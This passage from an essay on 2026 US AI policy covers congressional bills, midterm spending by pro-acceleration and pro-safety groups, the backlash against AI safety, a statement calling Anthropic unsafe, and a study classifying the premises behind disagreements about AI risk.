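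By mid-September, House committees had approved 11 AI bills, but none had reached a vote of the full House, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The Democrats then won both chambers of Congress in the November midterms and will take control in January. Athena Smith and two colleagues write in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026) that the Democrats' win won't end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard.

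An optimist can make a good case for one national law. If each state's rules cost a small company $200,000 to follow, fifty sets would cost $10 million, which might stop it from competing. The case is weaker if Congress removes the state laws and puts nothing in their place. Optimists who think markets will find the best path by themselves don't need to know what the federal rules would be, but those who expect good results only from good policies, as Noah Smith does, have a reason to ask before giving up the state rules.

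### Money and the backlash

Both sides funded campaigns in the 2026 midterms. In August 2025 the founders of Leading the Future, a political action committee that supports rapid AI development, announced that they had more than $100 million. Their backers included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic said it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The accelerationists began with at least five times as much as Anthropic gave, though neither sum is a total for the election. eNCA reported that by September Anthropic was leading an effort to match the other side's spending.

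The donations show that companies with money at stake care about the rules, but not what the donors believe. Andreessen would have a reason to give whether he thought regulation would kill patients or only wanted to protect his investments. The money also probably had little influence on the result, since AI was rarely the main issue in the campaign, as Athena Smith and her colleagues note. Investors still thought the result mattered. Technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in value in the days after the vote.

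Some people think the industry has also manufactured public hostility to AI safety. On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in a series of posts that drew more than 173 million views. Weeks of news coverage about AI's dangers followed, along with a wave of attacks on the people who warn about them. President Trump called the idea of AI "taking over the World" a "HOAX", and a Pentagon account asked for "Americanism, not effective altruism".

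For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026), Tyler Johnston collected more than 10,000 tweets with the help of AI tools and sorted them into nine lines of attack. One was that effective altruism is a "doomer cult", and another was that AI safety is tied to the "woke left". All nine rose sharply after the resignation. Johnston found that much of this activity came from an overlapping group of accounts connected to the White House, Andreessen Horowitz, and political groups such as Leading the Future.

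Johnston writes for *Model Republic*, a newsletter that takes a side in this fight. He searched for particular attacks and then studied the accounts that made them, so he could identify loud critics with ties to the industry but not measure what share of the backlash they produced. The sudden rise also doesn't prove coordination, because people who disliked the AI safety movement would have reacted to such a famous resignation anyway. He found commentators with no known ties to the industry making the same attacks, including some on the left who think the fear of AI is marketing hype.

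Johnston admits that rich donors also fund many of the groups that warn about AI. He argues that the charge of running a paid campaign applies to the accusers as much as to their targets. If so, looking at who has money doesn't help anyone decide who is right about the danger.

### A statement that doomers and accelerationists signed

On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* that the signers ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists. By the organisers' count, more than 1,000 people signed within a week.

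The statement accuses Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also criticise the company because in February 2026 it dropped its promise to pause on its own if its models became too dangerous. Tegmark signed the statement, as did Steven Pinker, whose *Enlightenment Now* is Danaher's main example of a techno-optimist argument.

People can sign such a statement for incompatible reasons. A safety researcher may want Anthropic to stop racing, while an accelerationist may object to its warnings about AI. Both can agree that the company's words don't match its actions and still lobby for opposite laws. Sacks had accused Anthropic of exaggerating the danger to win regulation. The safety researchers now accused it of adding to the danger, which, unlike Sacks's accusation, can be true only if the danger is real.

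Anthropic's best defence is that it is better to have a careful company in front, which is the argument for Plan C, the strategy Buterin criticised. Anthropic announced its training delay twelve days after the statement, though Amodei gave other reasons for the delay.

### Who has to prove their case

How people define techno-optimism might affect who has to prove what in these fights. Accelerationists often argue that stagnation is a greater danger than uncontrolled technology, as Okolo (2025) describes in *The paradox of AI accelerationism and the promise of public interest AI*. On that view, technology is presumed good, so anyone who wants a rule must first show that AI is dangerous. If optimism instead means expecting good results only when people steer technology well, it is fair to ask developers to show that their systems are safe.

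Some invented numbers show when this matters. Suppose a rule would cost society 1 if AI turns out to be safe, and would save 9 if AI turns out to be dangerous. If *p* is the probability that AI is dangerous, the rule is worth having when

9*p* > 1 − *p*, that is, when *p* > 0.1.

Someone who is sure that *p* is 1 percent will reject the rule, and someone who is sure that it is 30 percent will accept it, whatever either of them means by "techno-optimist". But a legislator may hear estimates from 5 to 20 percent and have no way to choose between them. The outcome then depends on who has the burden of proof, because neither side can prove whether the risk is above or below 10 percent. There will be no rule if its supporters have to prove that the risk is above 10 percent, but there will be one if developers have to prove that it is below.

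The same calculation shows how interests can affect a person's view without dishonesty. An investor may pay most of a rule's cost while other people get most of the protection. If the rule would cost him 1 and save him only 1, he will want it only when the risk is above 50 percent, so he and the legislator could agree about the danger and still disagree about the rule.

The best evidence about the source of these disagreements is *Why They Disagree*, by Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), which first appeared in December 2025. Its introduction draws the usual contrast between "techno-optimists" and "doomers", but the study analyses the arguments that guests made about AI's risks on Lex Fridman's podcast between 2018 and March 2026. The researchers used several AI models to break each argument into five kinds of premise: definitions, present facts, forecasts, beliefs about causes, and values.

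They then paired every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one from a different speaker. Of the 9,182 pairs, 82 percent contradicted each other. For each contradictory pair, the models looked for root disagreements, those that would remain if the two speakers settled everything else.

| Kind of premise | Share of root disagreements about existential risk |
|---|---|
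| Causes | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% |
| Present facts | 19.0% |
| Values | 11.1% |
| Definitions | about 4% |

For example, LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks people can't control superintelligence permanently, both consider extinction unacceptable. They disagree about two questions that defining optimism wouldn't settle: whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether many good AI systems could repair the damage done by a bad one.

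Debates about jobs were similar, and almost half of the root disagreements in them were about forecasts. Values mattered more in arguments about AI companions, where speakers disagreed about whether a relationship with a machine can count as real. But the sample for that topic was small, so the difference could be due to chance.

These results favour the view that disagreements come mainly from different estimates of risk. But podcast guests are mostly experts and public figures, who may reason differently from voters or members of Congress. The thousands of pairs also come from only 193 conclusions, so a few talkative guests could affect the result. Two people checked whether the models had extracted the speakers' arguments accurately and had no reservations about 196 of the 200 they reviewed, but this check did not cover how the models classified the disagreements.

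The study also can't rule out the influence of self-interest, because Koçak and colleagues analyse the reasons people give in public. A company's founder is unlikely to tell Fridman that he opposes a law because it would cost him money. He may not be aware of that motive himself if his investments have made low estimates of the risk more attractive to him.

The burden of proof may still matter even though definitions account for only a small share of the disagreements. That category covers disputes over the meaning of words such as "control", and the study examines arguments about how dangerous AI is more than arguments about what to do next. In one example, Altman and the investor Ray Dalio agree that AI will eliminate many jobs but disagree about whether a change that benefits people on average calls for urgent government action. The researchers classify this as a disagreement about values,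 but it is close to one about the burden of proof.

The debate over SB 1047 is consistent with the study. Optimism didn't distinguish the bill's supporters from its opponents, and the cost of compliance didn't distinguish Anthropic from OpenAI, but Hinton and Bengio disagreed with LeCun about how dangerous AI is. Interests better explain why one side had $100 million ready more than a year before the election.

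The burden of proof matters less as people learn more. In the example above, the legislator can't decide because the estimates run from 5–20 percent. If audits and incident reports narrowed the range to 12–20 percent, the rule would be justified whoever had the burden of proof, while a range of 5–8 percent would count against it. Clark has asked the public to force companies to publish their data, which would help narrow the range, as would the FRONTIER Act's audits. An accelerationist who is confident that AI is safe has as much reason to want that evidence as a doomer does, provided it is cheap to collect and doesn't become an excuse for endless delay.
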